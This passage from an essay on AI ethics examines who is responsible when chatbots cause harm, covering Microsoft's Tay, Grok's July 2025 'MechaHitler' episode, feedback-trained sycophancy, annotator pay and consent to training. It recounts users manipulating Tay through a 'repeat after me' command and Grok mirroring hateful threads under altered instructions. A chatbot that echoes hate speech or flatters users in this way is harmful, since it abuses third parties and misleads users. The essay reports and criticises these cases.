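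Trystan Goetze calls the relationship behind such duties moral entanglement. It arises when it is unclear where one person's agency ends and the behaviour of someone or something else begins. The parents helped make the child who he is, but he acts for himself. Similarly, engineers choose a system's training data and reward function and decide when its training is complete, so it is hard to separate their intentions from what the system later does. If it causes harm, they should do much of what a guilty person would have to do, such as apologising, compensating the victims, explaining what happened and changing the system.

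Goetze considers strict liability, the legal rule that makes people pay for certain harms without proof of fault. He thinks it may be good policy but does not settle how to morally judge the person who pays. He also wants to explain why engineers may take some credit when a system does good. If they can be proud of good behaviour they did not fully control, it is harder for them to disown the harmful behaviour.

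The account also applies to users, at least weakly. Goetze includes people who "design and use autonomous systems" among the entangled, and he measures the strength of an entanglement by how much the connection matters to a person's identity. A strong entanglement creates an obligation, while a weak one gives only a reason to act. Rating a few answers is hardly central to anyone's identity, so a user who later learns that her ratings helped make a chatbot flattering perhaps has some reason to report the fault, but no duty to apologise to strangers. She could also claim a very small share of the credit if the chatbot improved.

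Identity is an awkward measure, though, because someone devoted to GPT-4o might count as more entangled with it than an engineer who saw it as just another project. Goetze can reply that engineers also have professional duties, which come from their role and their ability to correct the system, but then that ability seems to matter more than identity. Applying the idea too widely is also risky, because a company that ignored clear warnings was at fault and should not be able to apologise as an unlucky parent would.

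### Microsoft's Tay

On March 23, 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that imitated a 19-year-old American woman, on Twitter as an experiment in conversation. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Tay the Racist Chatbot* (2016), Tay learned to converse partly by analysing the tweets people sent it and adopting their language. Within a day it was saying the Holocaust was made up and abusing women and black people. Microsoft shut it down after about 16 hours and more than 96,000 tweets.

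It is uncertain how much of this Tay learned from users. They could tell it to "repeat after me", and many of its worst tweets were repetitions. PCWorld reported that many people believed Tay also learned the phrases it repeated, but Microsoft did not explain how the attack worked. If Tay was only repeating, those tweets are not evidence about learning, and a command that lets users make a chatbot say anything is an ordinary design fault. Other tweets are harder to explain as repetition. When a writer for MIT Technology Review teased Tay about pop music, it replied with a remark about rape.

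Peter Lee, a Microsoft vice president, blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability. Fortune (2016) reported that many of them came from the message boards 4chan and 8chan. Microsoft had filtered Tay's output, studied how different groups of people used it and stress-tested it. Lee wrote that the company had prepared for many types of abuse but had overlooked this one. He added that users had never treated XiaoIce, a similar Microsoft chatbot in China, this way. But he took "full responsibility for not seeing this possibility ahead of time", which goes further than a blameless parent's apology because he was admitting a failure of foresight.

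Critics thought Tay's failure was predictable. Motherboard objected that Microsoft seemed to have missed Twitter's reputation for abuse. IBM's Watson had already learned to swear from an online slang dictionary. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* notes that Microsoft had given Tay prepared answers on some sensitive subjects, including the death of Eric Garner, whom New York police had put in a chokehold. The company had therefore foreseen that some conversations would go badly.

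Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017) argue more generally, in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, that "ignorance of a program's future behavior is no excuse". They accept that Microsoft may not have anticipated this particular attack, but think it should have expected Tay to do something unforeseen, because software that learns from the public is unpredictable. Matthias had treated unpredictability as a reason to excuse the maker, whereas Miller and colleagues treat it as a reason not to release the software until the maker has limited the damage it can do.

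Suppose that each tweet from Microsoft's chatbot Tay had a one in 10,000 chance of being abusive, independently of the others. The chance that none of 96,000 tweets would be abusive is then (1 − 1/10,000)^96,000, or about one in 15,000. On that assumption, Microsoft could not have known which tweet would be abusive, but it could have been almost certain that at least one would be.

Miller and colleagues suggest that people should have monitored Tay closely enough to keep its offensive tweets from the public. The attackers would then not have known whether they were succeeding. Such monitoring would have been harder than Miller and colleagues imply, since Tay was sending about 100 tweets a minute. At ten seconds per tweet, reviewing them all would have taken about 17 people at any one time. Microsoft could have afforded them, or it could have let Tay talk to fewer people.

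Tay is a poor example of a harm that no one is responsible for. Microsoft could have limited the risk, and the attackers knew what they were doing and intended the harm. Miller and colleagues say that the people who train such software share responsibility for it. But many people simply chatted with Tay, and they did nothing wrong even if their tweets helped shape it. A week later, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online during testing, a mistake unrelated to learning.

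### Grok in July 2025

Something that looked very similar happened nine years later on the same platform, by then called X. Users there can ask Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, questions by tagging it in a post. On July 8, 2025, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". In one exchange described by PolitiFact, a user asked which historical figure could best deal with a supposed problem, and Grok named Hitler. Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", as quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

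xAI's statement on the incident attributes Grok's behavior to an update to the software around the model, although the preceding account suggests that users had corrupted Grok as they had corrupted Tay. The update added outdated instructions at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7. They told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to be engaging. As a result, Grok tended to continue in the same spirit when a thread contained hate speech. xAI switched Grok off at 3:13 p.m. the next day, after about 16 hours, and then deleted the instructions.

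In xAI's explanation, users' posts affected Grok only as material it read while writing a reply, which is the fast loop within a conversation. xAI said the fault was independent of the underlying language model, so the posts had not trained it. But in the same statement, xAI gave "increased abusive usage" as its reason for switching Grok off, which makes users sound more important than the rest of its explanation does. Engadget noted that some of the Nazi references had come without any prompting. The explanation is also xAI's own, and a company may prefer blaming old code to blaming its model.

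If the account is accurate, there was hardly a responsibility gap. Matthias thought programmers remained responsible for programs whose rules they could read and correct, and xAI's instructions were in plain English. The model's reaction to them was harder to understand, since xAI had to run experiments to find which lines had caused the problem. But xAI could have run such experiments before the update. It says it normally tests Grok against the range of personalities found on X, but it did not explain why those tests failed to prevent the incident.

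### Whether the gap narrows with experience

Each well-publicised failure makes it harder to plead ignorance. By July 2025 xAI could learn from Tay and from several failures of its own. Fortune (2025) reported that in February an employee changed Grok's instructions without approval, and Grok briefly refused to use sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. In May another unauthorised change made Grok bring up South African race relations. xAI then promised new safeguards, according to VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. The July update was the third change to Grok's instructions in five months to reach the public without an adequate check.

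xAI called the July episode an isolated incident, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. The U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) calls xAI's failure to take reasonable precautions "reckless" and the episode part of a pattern, noting that in May Grok had also questioned the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust. The record supports the senators, because recklessness means taking a known risk, and by July xAI almost certainly knew about this one.

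Within days, the new Grok 4 model failed in a stranger way. When people asked for its surname, it searched the internet and found the viral joke about "MechaHitler". Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation, in which the company also says it had changed the prompts to prevent this. People's reactions to one failure had contributed to another without any retraining. This is closer to what Matthias had in mind, because even a careful developer might not have thought of it.

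The gap therefore narrows for kinds of failure that have already happened and become public. No developer can now claim to be surprised when strangers feed hatred to a chatbot that imitates them. But developers could learn little from Tay about chatbots that flatter people who mean no harm, and companies keep giving their systems new tasks, where the systems can fail in new ways. If a company has taken reasonable precautions and something unforeseen still happens, Matthias may be right that nobody deserves blame. Goetze's duties to apologise, compensate and repair are most useful in those cases.

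Past failures weaken some users' excuses more than others'. After Tay, someone who deliberately teaches a chatbot to abuse people can hardly claim they didn't know it might work. But an ordinary user can't learn from news of these failures how a company will use her thumbs-up or how much it will count, so her excuse is nearly as good as it was in 2016.

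## The case for sharing responsibility with users

An ordinary user whose thumbs-up helped make a chatbot flattering has a good excuse if anyone blames her. But people sometimes have a duty to deal with a harm that nobody blames them for, and according to two views in AI ethics, users have such duties. On the first, distributed responsibility, every member of the network that produced a harm is responsible for it. On the second, collective political responsibility, users share a duty to change the conditions that allow the harm. Supporters of either view have to explain how someone can be responsible for a result she could not have changed alone.

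### A million ratings

In the earlier hypothetical, one round of training raised the chatbot's share of agreeable answers from 50% to about 88%. Suppose users had rated half a million answers in each style and approved of 350,000 agreeable ones (70%) and 300,000 candid ones (60%).

Removing a single thumbs-up from an agreeable answer lowers the approval rate for that style from 70% to 349,999/499,999, or about 69.99994%. After training, the chatbot gives one fewer agreeable answer in every 800,000, which nobody would notice. If a different random sample of users had rated the answers, the gap in approval would typically have shifted by about 0.1 percentage points, more than a thousand times as much as removing the thumbs-up.

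When a company uses ratings to make a yes-or-no decision, a single rating usually has no effect. Suppose the company releases any new version that wins at least 55% of a million comparisons, and a flattering version wins 600,000. More than 50,000 people would have to change their choices to stop the release.

The separate effects don't add up to the joint effect either. Removing a thumbs-up lowers the average approval of a style, and removing a thumbs-down raises it. If one removes each rating in turn, puts it back and adds up all the changes in the approval rates, the total is zero. Yet the million ratings, under the company's settings, moved the chatbot from 50% to 88%. Economists can divide up such an effect using the Shapley value, which averages what each rating adds over every order in which the ratings could have arrived. Those shares add up to the joint effect, but nobody can calculate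 one person's share without knowing what everyone else did.

A single click can still have an effect. If the chatbot gave a billion answers a day, that one thumbs-up would account for about 1,260 agreeable answers daily. Real training is noisier than the formula, so the click's true effect is unpredictable.

### How distributed responsibility works

Floridi (2016), in *Faultless responsibility*, argues that ethics usually overlooks harms of this kind because it looks for somebody's bad intention. If Alice and Bob each do what they intend, and their actions together cause harm, it does not follow that they meant to cause it. Each act may have been morally neutral, which Floridi defines as having no moral weight or too little to count. He compares such cases to the "invisible hand" that economists see in markets. He proposes starting from the people affected. If a chatbot leaves people worse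 off, that is reason enough to ask who can change it, whatever anyone intended.

The scheme borrows from backpropagation, the method that engineers use to train neural networks. A network produces an output, and the training program measures the error and passes it back through the network to correct each connection. Floridi treats a group of people, or a whole society, in a similar way:

1. Identify the harmful outcome.
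2. Identify the network of agents who caused it.
3. Treat each of them, to begin with, as equally and fully responsible.
4. Correct the outcome by means such as laws, codes of conduct and incentives.
5. Repeat until the outcome is acceptable.

For a flattering chatbot, the network would include the engineers who designed the reward, the managers who approved the release and the users who clicked. In the third and most controversial step, Floridi gives every agent the whole responsibility, whereas backpropagation corrects each connection according to its own effect on the error. He was inspired by strict liability, which can make an owner pay for what their animal does. But full responsibility is only the default. Someone who shows that she had no part in the outcome has none, and others may have less than the full amount.

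Two Dutch court cases show how there can be exceptions to the default. Traffic rules let two cyclists ride side by side, but not three. In 1948 the Dutch Supreme Court ruled that when a third cyclist joins a pair, each of the three is entirely responsible, because any of them can easily end the violation. Another rule let up to three boats moor side by side on a river. In a 1931 case where a fourth boat had joined three others, the court ruled that only the fourth was responsible, because it would have been much harder for the other three to move.

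Floridi wants to prevent harm, not to punish people for bad luck. He therefore wants the rule announced publicly, so that all the agents know it and know that the others know it too. Cyclists who expect a fine will keep an eye on each other. He thinks that the more people expect to be held responsible, the more likely it is that some of them will call for caution. The announcement is also his main answer to the complaint that responsibility without fault is unfair, though he accepts that it is unfair in some tragic cases.

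Most people who rate a chatbot's answers are in a worse position than the cyclists. A cyclist can see the third rider coming and end the offence by braking, but a rater cannot see the other ratings, and withdrawing her own would not stop their combined effect. She may not even know that the company trains on ratings, in which case she has not had the announcement that is supposed to make the scheme fair. She is more like the owner of one of the first three boats. The provider is more like the owner of the fourth, because it can change the weight of the ratings or withhold the release. Applied with care, Floridi's scheme gives her little responsibility and gives the provider most of it, for much the same reason as the argument from control. Users could bear more responsibility under the scheme if a company told them what their ratings did and let them withdraw old ones, because they would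 then have fewer excuses.

The scheme could also make the data worse. Floridi admits that cautious people may respond to the threat of responsibility by holding back while reckless people carry on. Suppose a fifth of the chatbot's raters are careful and approve of 60% of answers in both styles, while the rest approve of 72.5% of agreeable answers and 60% of candid ones. Together they produce the example's approval rates of 70% and 60%. If the careful raters stop rating as a precaution, the gap between the approval rates widens from 10 points to 12.5, and training raises the agreeable share to 92% instead of 88%. Floridi suggests incentives to balance such effects, but in this case it would be simpler not to threaten the careful raters with responsibility.

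### Responsibility as a duty to speak up

In *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, the Marburg philosopher Eva Buddeberg (2026) gives users a duty that is easier to carry out. She takes responsibility to mean, in part, being ready to justify one's actions to the people they affect. She adds the German philosopher Karl-Otto Apel's idea that everyone capable of taking part in public discussion shares a responsibility to uncover problems, get them discussed and make sure that somebody has the task of solving them. This responsibility comes before any particular job or legal duty, varies with a person's power to act, and leaves individual liability in place.

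Buddeberg concludes that citizens are responsible for AI in two capacities, as users and as members of the political public. Her examples mostly concern larger problems than a flattering chatbot, such as the conditions of annotators in East Africa and South-East Asia, who often work long hours on very short contracts for poor pay, and whose work few users know about. But her account also fits feedback well. A user who notices that a chatbot praises terrible business plans can click thumbs-down, but the company can interpret that click as it likes. If she describes the problem in public, other users can compare their experiences and journalists can ask the company about it. People who posted GPT-4o's silliest compliments in April 2025 did roughly this, though they may not have thought of it as a duty.

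However, people can only discuss what they can see, and the company has most of the evidence. Buddeberg also worries that the largest technology companies increasingly control the platforms where these discussions take place. She replies that the duty to oppose injustice does not depend mainly on the chance of success, because collective protest can at least keep an injustice from growing and keep people aware of it. This is a good reason to keep opposing a serious injustice, but a weaker reason to spend time campaigning about a chatbot's tone.

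### From sweatshops to feedback

Buddeberg also draws on the American political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who developed her account of responsibility by thinking about cheap clothes. Young (2005), in *Responsibility and Global Justice*, describes a chain of production in which a shop may have no legal responsibility for the factories that supply it. The retailer J.C. Penney had more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries. Factory owners who beat or cheat workers do wrong and deserve punishment. But some owners can truthfully say that competition and pressure from buyers make it hard for them to raise wages, and if a court closes one factory, another opens elsewhere. Young calls this a structural injustice, meaning that people who mostly follow accepted rules in pursuit of their own goals together put others at risk of domination or deprivation.

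Young distinguishes two models of responsibility. Under the liability model, people are responsible if they caused a particular harm, and the purpose of identifying them is usually to punish them or make them pay. Under her own social connection model, everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust process has a responsibility to help change it. This responsibility mainly concerns the future and does not imply guilt. One shopper who boycotts sweatshop clothes will not improve working conditions, so people can fulfil the responsibility only by acting with others. Young intended the social connection model to supplement the liability model, because finding a factory manager guilty "does not absolve" the brands or the shoppers.

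Mühlhoff (2025), in *The Ethics of AI*, applies a similar idea to people who use digital services. His main subject is predictive AI, which uses data from many people to make guesses about others, for example when an employer screens job applicants. A person who shares her data freely may therefore help a company treat a stranger unfairly. Similarly, the people who supply feedback to chatbots trained on ratings are often not the people it harms.

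Rainer Mühlhoff objects to distributed responsibility because he thinks it treats the outcome as a sum of small contributions. He writes that users' shared behaviour "enables, but does not cumulatively cause" predictive AI. He compares users to a crowd whose members react to each other and build up a momentum that none of them controls. He therefore sees no sense in singling out a particular user's responsibility.

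The million ratings partly support Mühlhoff, because the effects of removing them one at a time do not add up to the effect of removing them all together. But averages have this property even when raters never influence each other, so it does not show that the raters behave like a crowd. Mühlhoff's criticism is also not quite fair to Floridi, who gives each agent full responsibility by default and does not need to measure anyone's causal share. They differ more clearly over the remedy. Floridi wants to use rules and incentives to change how people in the network behave, while Mühlhoff wants those people to change the rules.

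Mühlhoff calls the users of digital services a serial collectivity. In *Gender as Seriality*, Young had taken the concept from Jean-Paul Sartre to describe women as a social collective without assuming that they share an identity. Sartre's example was people waiting for a bus, who do the same thing for similar reasons but have no common project. The million raters are a series in this sense. They use the same buttons, and each thinks of her click as a private matter between her and the chatbot.

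Mühlhoff argues that users have a duty to stop being a series by making the effects of their behaviour a public issue. They should begin by challenging the stories that companies tell about AI, and the result should be strict regulation of the industry. Choosing products carefully is no substitute for this, and people who avoid digital services still belong to the political community that has to act. McKeown's *Individuals as Agents of Justice* likewise concludes from Young's work that individuals should take part in global civil society. Chatbot users, for example, might support a law that requires providers to test for sycophancy or to disclose how they train on feedback.

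Mühlhoff and Young disagree about whose responsibility this is. Young calls it shared: each person is partly and personally responsible, though nobody can isolate their own part. Mühlhoff assigns it to users and non-users together as a political community, and does not want to hold the individual consumer responsible as a solitary moral agent. Young's version makes it easier to explain why a particular person should go to a meeting or sign a petition.

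Mühlhoff also says most users share an unspoken sense of entitlement to services that exploit people's data, even if they believe they have no choice. This seems too harsh. Buddeberg points out that AI has become almost impossible to avoid in many areas of life, unlike the surplus clothes that most shoppers in rich countries could do without. An employee whose company requires her to use a chatbot is not acting out of entitlement, though she can still vote and complain.

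### Careless, malicious and organised raters

A user might click thumbs-up on an agreeable answer without reading it, when an honest reading would have led her to click thumbs-down. In the example with a million ratings, her mistake adds about four agreeable answers per million. Floridi would at first count her among those responsible, but she could reply that she had almost no ability to prevent the outcome. Buddeberg would expect her to be able to give a reason for her rating if asked, and to speak up if she noticed the flattery. Mühlhoff would consider her carelessness normal for users, and would say that she has the same duty as a careful rater and that rating more carefully would not fulfil it.

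Rating an answer carefully takes a few seconds, and in a system that gives a billion answers a day, it could affect thousands of them. This gives users a modest reason to rate honestly when they can judge an answer, but it is a poor basis for blaming them.

A malicious rater who gives the same false thumbs-up has exactly the same effect, so effects alone can't distinguish the two users morally. Floridi, however, keeps individual responsibility for acts that are already wrong in themselves, and Young keeps the liability model for people who knowingly do wrong. Mühlhoff's refusal to single out users makes sense for ordinary shared habits, but sabotage isn't one of them. All three can therefore accept that the malicious rater deserves blame for what she tried to do. Blaming her for the chatbot's flattery would be an exaggeration, because the chatbot would have flattered people practically as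 much without her.

An organised group can make a visible difference, as in the earlier example of feedback given in bad faith. Its members know about each other and the plan, so Floridi's default of full responsibility seems fair to them, but not to strangers. That default still fits the leaders best, since they can call off the plan, whereas one member who leaves will hardly change the result. The group has a common goal, so it is no longer a series in Mühlhoff's terms, and people can reasonably blame it as a group.

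*Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* objects that Young's model plays down the culpability of the American people, who as a political collective re-elected George W. Bush and so voted to continue the Iraq war. This argument applies less well to users who preferred a flattering chatbot. Voters know that they are taking part in an election and that the winner will govern, whereas GPT-4o's testers faced no such choice. The argument would apply better if a company announced that users' ratings would decide between two models and explained how the models differed.

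A group can also organise to correct a fault, for example by agreeing to give low ratings to empty praise. Its members have then taken the step from a series to a collective that Mühlhoff asks for. He would probably still tell them to focus on regulation, because the company decides how much their ratings count and can change that at any time.

### Whether a crowd can have duties

Only an agent can have a duty, and a million strangers do not seem to form one agent. *Moral Responsibility, AI, and Complex Collectives* (Kiener, 2023) counts users among the "many hands" that make it hard to attribute responsibility for AI, which is one reason some philosophers expect responsibility gaps. *Embedding responsibility in intelligent systems* (Stahl, 2023) makes a similar point about the "ecosystem" of people, companies and technology around an AI system. A subject of responsibility normally needs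 awareness, rationality, the ability to react to praise or punishment, and the power to change things, and an ecosystem as a whole is unlikely to have these.

Mühlhoff accepts much of this. He writes that crowds are not moral subjects in the usual sense and that users are not really a collective at all. In his account, the collective that should take responsibility comes into being by taking it. This leaves it unclear who has the duty beforehand, since a group that does not exist yet cannot be at fault for failing to form.

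The puzzle does not arise if the duty belongs to individuals, as Young and Floridi hold. Each person can have a duty to help create a group that can act, just as strangers on a beach may each have a duty to help form a human chain to save someone who is drowning. This duty has limits, because a chain needs enough people who know about the emergency, and one person who wades in alone achieves nothing.

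Bernd Stahl takes a different approach, which he calls meta-responsibility. Existing duties stay in place, so a programmer is still responsible for the quality of her code, and a company for the consequences of the systems it uses. Meta-responsibility is the work of coordinating these duties so that they support each other and somebody can always answer for the outcome. Stahl thinks this requires clear boundaries for the ecosystem, enough knowledge among its members and a form of governance that can adapt. In the case of GPT-4o, it might have meant that a named person at OpenAI had to respond when testers were uneasy or users reported flattery. But Stahl admits that it is an open question whether such an ecosystem also needs someone to be responsible for the whole. Unless a regulator or a company takes on the coordination, it may not get done.

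The objection therefore rules out blaming "the users" as if they were a single person. Individual users could still have a duty to join a group acting together, although that duty is weak where no such group exists.

### What the duty asks of each person

If everybody has a duty, each person can wait for the others to act. Floridi acknowledges this danger, writing that "everybody's problem becomes nobody's responsibility". He would make each person fully responsible, so that nobody can use the others as an excuse. But a user who learns that she is fully responsible for a chatbot's flattery still doesn't know what to do. She could stop rating, which might make matters worse, or rate more carefully, which would change very little.

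Young gives more guidance. As Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, in its review of *Responsibility for Justice*, explains, her last book names four things that affect what one can ask of a person or an institution:

- Power is the influence someone has over the process. A university that buys chatbot access for thousands of students can make demands that a single student cannot.
- Privilege makes it easier to act and to change one's habits. A well-paid software engineer can give up a convenient tool or spend time on a campaign more easily than someone with two jobs.
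- Interest gives victims a special part in bringing about change. The relatives of people whom a chatbot encouraged in their delusions know what happened and have a strong motive to prevent it from happening again.
- Collective ability is the capacity to mobilise others. Members of a teachers' union or a medical association already have an organisation that can study the problem and negotiate.

By these standards, most people who occasionally rate an answer need to do very little, while deployers and professional bodies need to do considerably more. The standards do not specify how much is enough. Young recognised that people contribute to many injustices and cannot work on all of them, so she left individuals some freedom to choose. For example, someone who campaigns for better conditions in clothing factories can reasonably cite that work to explain why she has done nothing about chatbots.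 Others may still criticise people for doing too little or for doing something useless.

Mühlhoff is more open to the objection because he deliberately offers no checklist. He wants people to develop a critical attitude and use practical wisdom to work out what that means in a particular case. This gives a user no way to tell whether she has fulfilled her duty, and a duty that nobody can be sure of fulfilling is easy to ignore. It may still be sensible advice for starting a political movement, since its members have to work out their demands together.

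### Whether companies benefit from the idea

Maitra and colleagues worry that talk of users' duties distracts people from what companies should do. Mühlhoff shares this worry, and calls shifting ethical responsibility onto consumers "responsibilisation". He criticises governments that respond to climate change by nudging people into better habits while leaving industry alone. He gives users a duty to demand regulation, so users who fulfil it increase the pressure on companies. A provider could hardly defend its conduct by citing its customers' failure to demand regulation.

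He also sees a danger in the opposite mistake of leaving users out of the ethics of AI. If people believe that only politicians and companies can act, they may conclude that their own actions make no difference and become resigned. Politicians would then have less reason to regulate, he argues, and companies could escape responsibility. This is plausible, but it depends on how people react to being told they are responsible, which is an empirical question.

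Floridi's scheme is easier to misuse. A company could welcome its default, under which everyone in the network is equally and fully responsible, because it treats a user who clicked once the same as the people who designed the reward. Floridi can point to the case of the four boats, in which the court placed all the responsibility on the one party that could easily have prevented the problem. But the default still affects who has to argue that they were not responsible. It would be absurd to ask millions of users to show that they could not have stopped a release when the provider already has records that would show this. The scheme would work better in a feedback loop if full responsibility were the default only for those who can see the combined ratings or change how they count.

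Young's language of responsibility without blame carries a similar risk if it is applied to everyone. She thought that blame makes people defensive and that they are more willing to act if nobody accuses them. This makes sense for shoppers, and perhaps for retailers several contracts away from a factory. It would be too lenient on a provider that chose the reward, heard its own experts' doubts and released the model anyway. Young's theory allows for such cases, because she keeps the liability model for those who knowingly do wrong.

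## The case that people who give feedback are owed protection

When people rate a chatbot's answers, annotators give the company that trains it their working hours, and users give it their judgement and often a private conversation. One view in AI ethics therefore starts with what companies owe these contributors, and turns only afterwards to what contributors owe others. On this view, companies' main duties are to treat annotators fairly as workers, get real consent from users and choose more fairly whose judgements count.

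### Where the claims come from

Mühlhoff uses the term "human-aided AI" for systems that depend on people's continuing reactions, often without those people noticing. Google Search is one of his examples. When someone clicks on a search result, the link first takes her to a Google server, which records the click and forwards her to the page. If she returns with the "back" button, Google can take that as a sign that the page disappointed her. News and events keep changing, so the search engine has to keep learning from its users.

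Facebook had to work harder for its data. In 2007 designers observed that people mostly avoided labelling photos, but the company later needed labelled faces to train its face recognition. It began to suggest names beside each face and told people when a friend had tagged them, which made tagging a way to be sociable. From 2017 it labelled faces itself and asked the people it had recognised to confirm. They could accept the tag, stay untagged, or say the photo showed somebody else. Mühlhoff points out that staying untagged, even to protect one's privacy, was as useful for training as accepting the tag, because both confirmed that the system had recognised the right person.

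He concludes that companies often turn a machine learning problem into the interface design problem of getting people to produce the right data. When a pleasant interface is not enough, companies pay people who need the money, often in poorer countries. His claim that part of a system's computation takes place in users' brains is harder to accept, since a lexicographer who records how people speak does not turn them into parts of the dictionary. But if a company has designed its product to get useful work out of its users, they can have a claim to fair treatment even if they are not components of the system.

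Not all such work is exploitation. In 2003 the computer scientist Luis von Ahn and his colleagues released an online game in which two strangers scored points by describing a picture with the same word. In four months, almost 14,000 players produced nearly 1.3 million labels for about 290,000 images. Nobody paid them, but they knew that the labels would train image recognition. According to Mühlhoff, Facebook did not tell its users that their tags would train face recognition.

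Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025) base people's claims on dependence instead of contribution. In *Ethical risk for AI*, they distinguish those who decide about a risk, those who benefit from it and those exposed to it. Someone is "at ethical risk" if she depends on another person's decisions about an AI system, and that person could harm or wrong her by neglecting a responsibility. Her dependence becomes domination if she cannot control the risks and no effective rules limit the decision-maker's power. A robotaxi passenger depends on the company that developed the car, but she chose the ride and the company is accountable to her. A pedestrian on the same street did not choose to be near the car and can do little except campaign for a ban.

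Douglas and colleagues count people who prepare training data among those with a stake in a system. Their examples are robotaxis and surgical tools, but the idea also fits feedback well. A user who can switch off training is roughly like a robotaxi passenger, who chose to ride. If she pastes a friend's messages into a chat, the friend is like a pedestrian, who had no say in the risk. An annotator accepted her job, but someone else decides what she has to look at, and she may have no other offer.

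### Fair work for annotators

*Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how companies train their models, quotes Anthropic's description of the annotators' work behind Claude 3. Besides choosing between two answers, annotators judged outputs against a range of criteria and attacked the model to find safety weaknesses. Such attacks can involve reading and writing unpleasant things.

Much data work takes place in low-wage countries. For *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026), Wilson, Mair and colleagues surveyed 134 data workers in Kenya in December 2025. Most of them labelled data, half moderated content, and a quarter verified user preferences, which is probably the task closest to rating a chatbot's answers. Seventy-nine said they had worked directly for a large technology company, 51 of them for OpenAI.

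Respondents most commonly earned $200 to $300 a month, compared with a national average of $540. About half worked 40 to 60 hours a week. Someone who earned $250 a month for 50 hours a week would make about $1.15 an hour. Sixty respondents saw graphic content every day and another 25 saw it every other day, but those who saw more of it did not earn more.

The respondents came from a messaging channel organised by a workers' collective, whose members may have more grievances than other workers. The survey also mixes annotators with content moderators, who see graphic material more often. So the figures do not describe a typical chatbot annotator, but they are still good evidence that employers can expose people to graphic material without paying them extra.

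Low pay is avoidable. Thirty experienced annotators on *InterMT* (2025), a research project in Beijing, earned an estimated $8.56 to $10.23 an hour, when the local minimum wage was $3.66, and had weekends off. A small research project can afford to pay more generously than a company that needs thousands of workers. But raising the pay of a thousand Kenyan workers from $250 a month to the national average would cost about $3.5 million a year, or the price of seven of the smaller data contracts that Lambert describes.

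The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit founded by large technology companies, has published voluntary guidelines for this work. It asks companies to pay at least a local living wage, try out each task on a small scale, write clear instructions and give workers a way to raise problems. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of research on the industry, reports that several industry teams have begun experimenting with similar measures, including new pay structures, mental health support and better communication between engineers and annotators. Wilson, Mair and colleagues add that subcontracting makes it hard to tell who is accountable for working conditions, and they want companies to report those conditions publicly.

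Communication between annotators and the company matters for the model as well as for the workers. An annotator who noticed that Meta's instruction to reward engaging replies favoured flattery could have warned the company early, but only if someone there would listen. Better pay alone would have given her no influence over the instruction.

### Consent to training

People can consent to something only if they know about it and can refuse. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all let users refuse, but they treat silence as agreement. OpenAI says in *What if I want to keep my history on but disable model training?* that data sharing is on by default for free, Plus and Pro users. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), people who do not want their chats to train its models must turn off the "Keep activity" setting. OpenAI and Anthropic give business customers more protection by leaving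 their data out of training by default.

Anthropic used to train on consumers' conversations only if they had switched the setting on. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) recorded the reversal of that default in August 2025. Anthropic's help page still describes training as something that users "choose to allow", but under the British version of its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), the company may train on conversations "unless you opt out". The second wording more accurately describes what happens to someone who never opens her settings. Anthropic keeps a user's conversations for five years if she allows training and 30 days if she does not, according to its *Updates to our consumer terms*.

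At all three companies, ratings are an exception to the opt-out.

| Provider | Personal conversations | A rating given with training switched off |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Used unless the user opts out | May share the entire conversation for training |
| Google | Used unless the user turns off "Keep activity" | Shares the last 24 hours of chats, including uploaded files |
| Anthropic | Used unless the user opts out | Shares the related conversation for training |

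This exception is reasonable because a company cannot learn much from a thumbs-down without seeing the answer. But a user who has switched training off has already told the company what she wants, and she may not realise that clicking a thumb overrides it. Google's rule is the broadest. A thumbs-down on a recipe in the evening could send the company that morning's chat about a medical test, and its reviewers may read it. If the chat included a letter from her sister, the company would receive that too, without the sister having any say.

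Withdrawing data is also harder than refusing to share it. OpenAI's opt-out covers only new conversations. Google lets users delete their chats, but it keeps a copy of any chat that human reviewers have already seen, disconnected from the account, for up to three years. Google's settings also do not stop it from turning chats into anonymised data to improve its services.

In the European Union and Britain, Google cites its "legitimate interests" rather than users' consent as the legal basis for most of this, including improving its models with their chats. For audio and video recordings, however, it asks for consent and leaves the setting off until the user agrees. Google evidently finds it practical to ask first when the data seems sensitive enough, and a typed conversation about an illness can be as sensitive as a recording.

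### Whose judgements count

Anthropic recruited annotators in the United States for an early model in 2022. *Decoding Alignment* reports that 68% of them were white, about 80% were 45 or younger and more than 70% had a university degree. For Claude 3 and Claude 4, it found only a general statement that Anthropic works with several data work platforms.

Ratings come only from users who choose to give them, so they leave out people who do not use chatbots, including those whose language the chatbots handle badly. The texts available for training have a similar bias. Wilson, Mair and colleagues found that English accounts for 57% of the text on Hugging Face, a large public collection of AI datasets, though only 18% of people speak it.

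The choice of raters can reverse what a system learns. Suppose that 60% of younger people prefer a chatbot's casual style to its formal one, but only 20% of older people do. If older people make 10% of the comparisons, the casual style wins 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 56% of them. If they make 40%, it wins only 0.6 × 0.60 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 44%. If the chatbot starts out using each style half the time and the company trains it on Bradley-Terry rewards with β = 0.1, it will end up using the casual style in about 92% of its answers with the first set of raters and 8% with the second.

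A representative sample would not protect everyone. In this example, the formal style wins only if older people make more than a quarter of the comparisons. If they are a tenth of the population, it loses even when the sample is representative. A group that small needs some other protection, such as a separate style setting.

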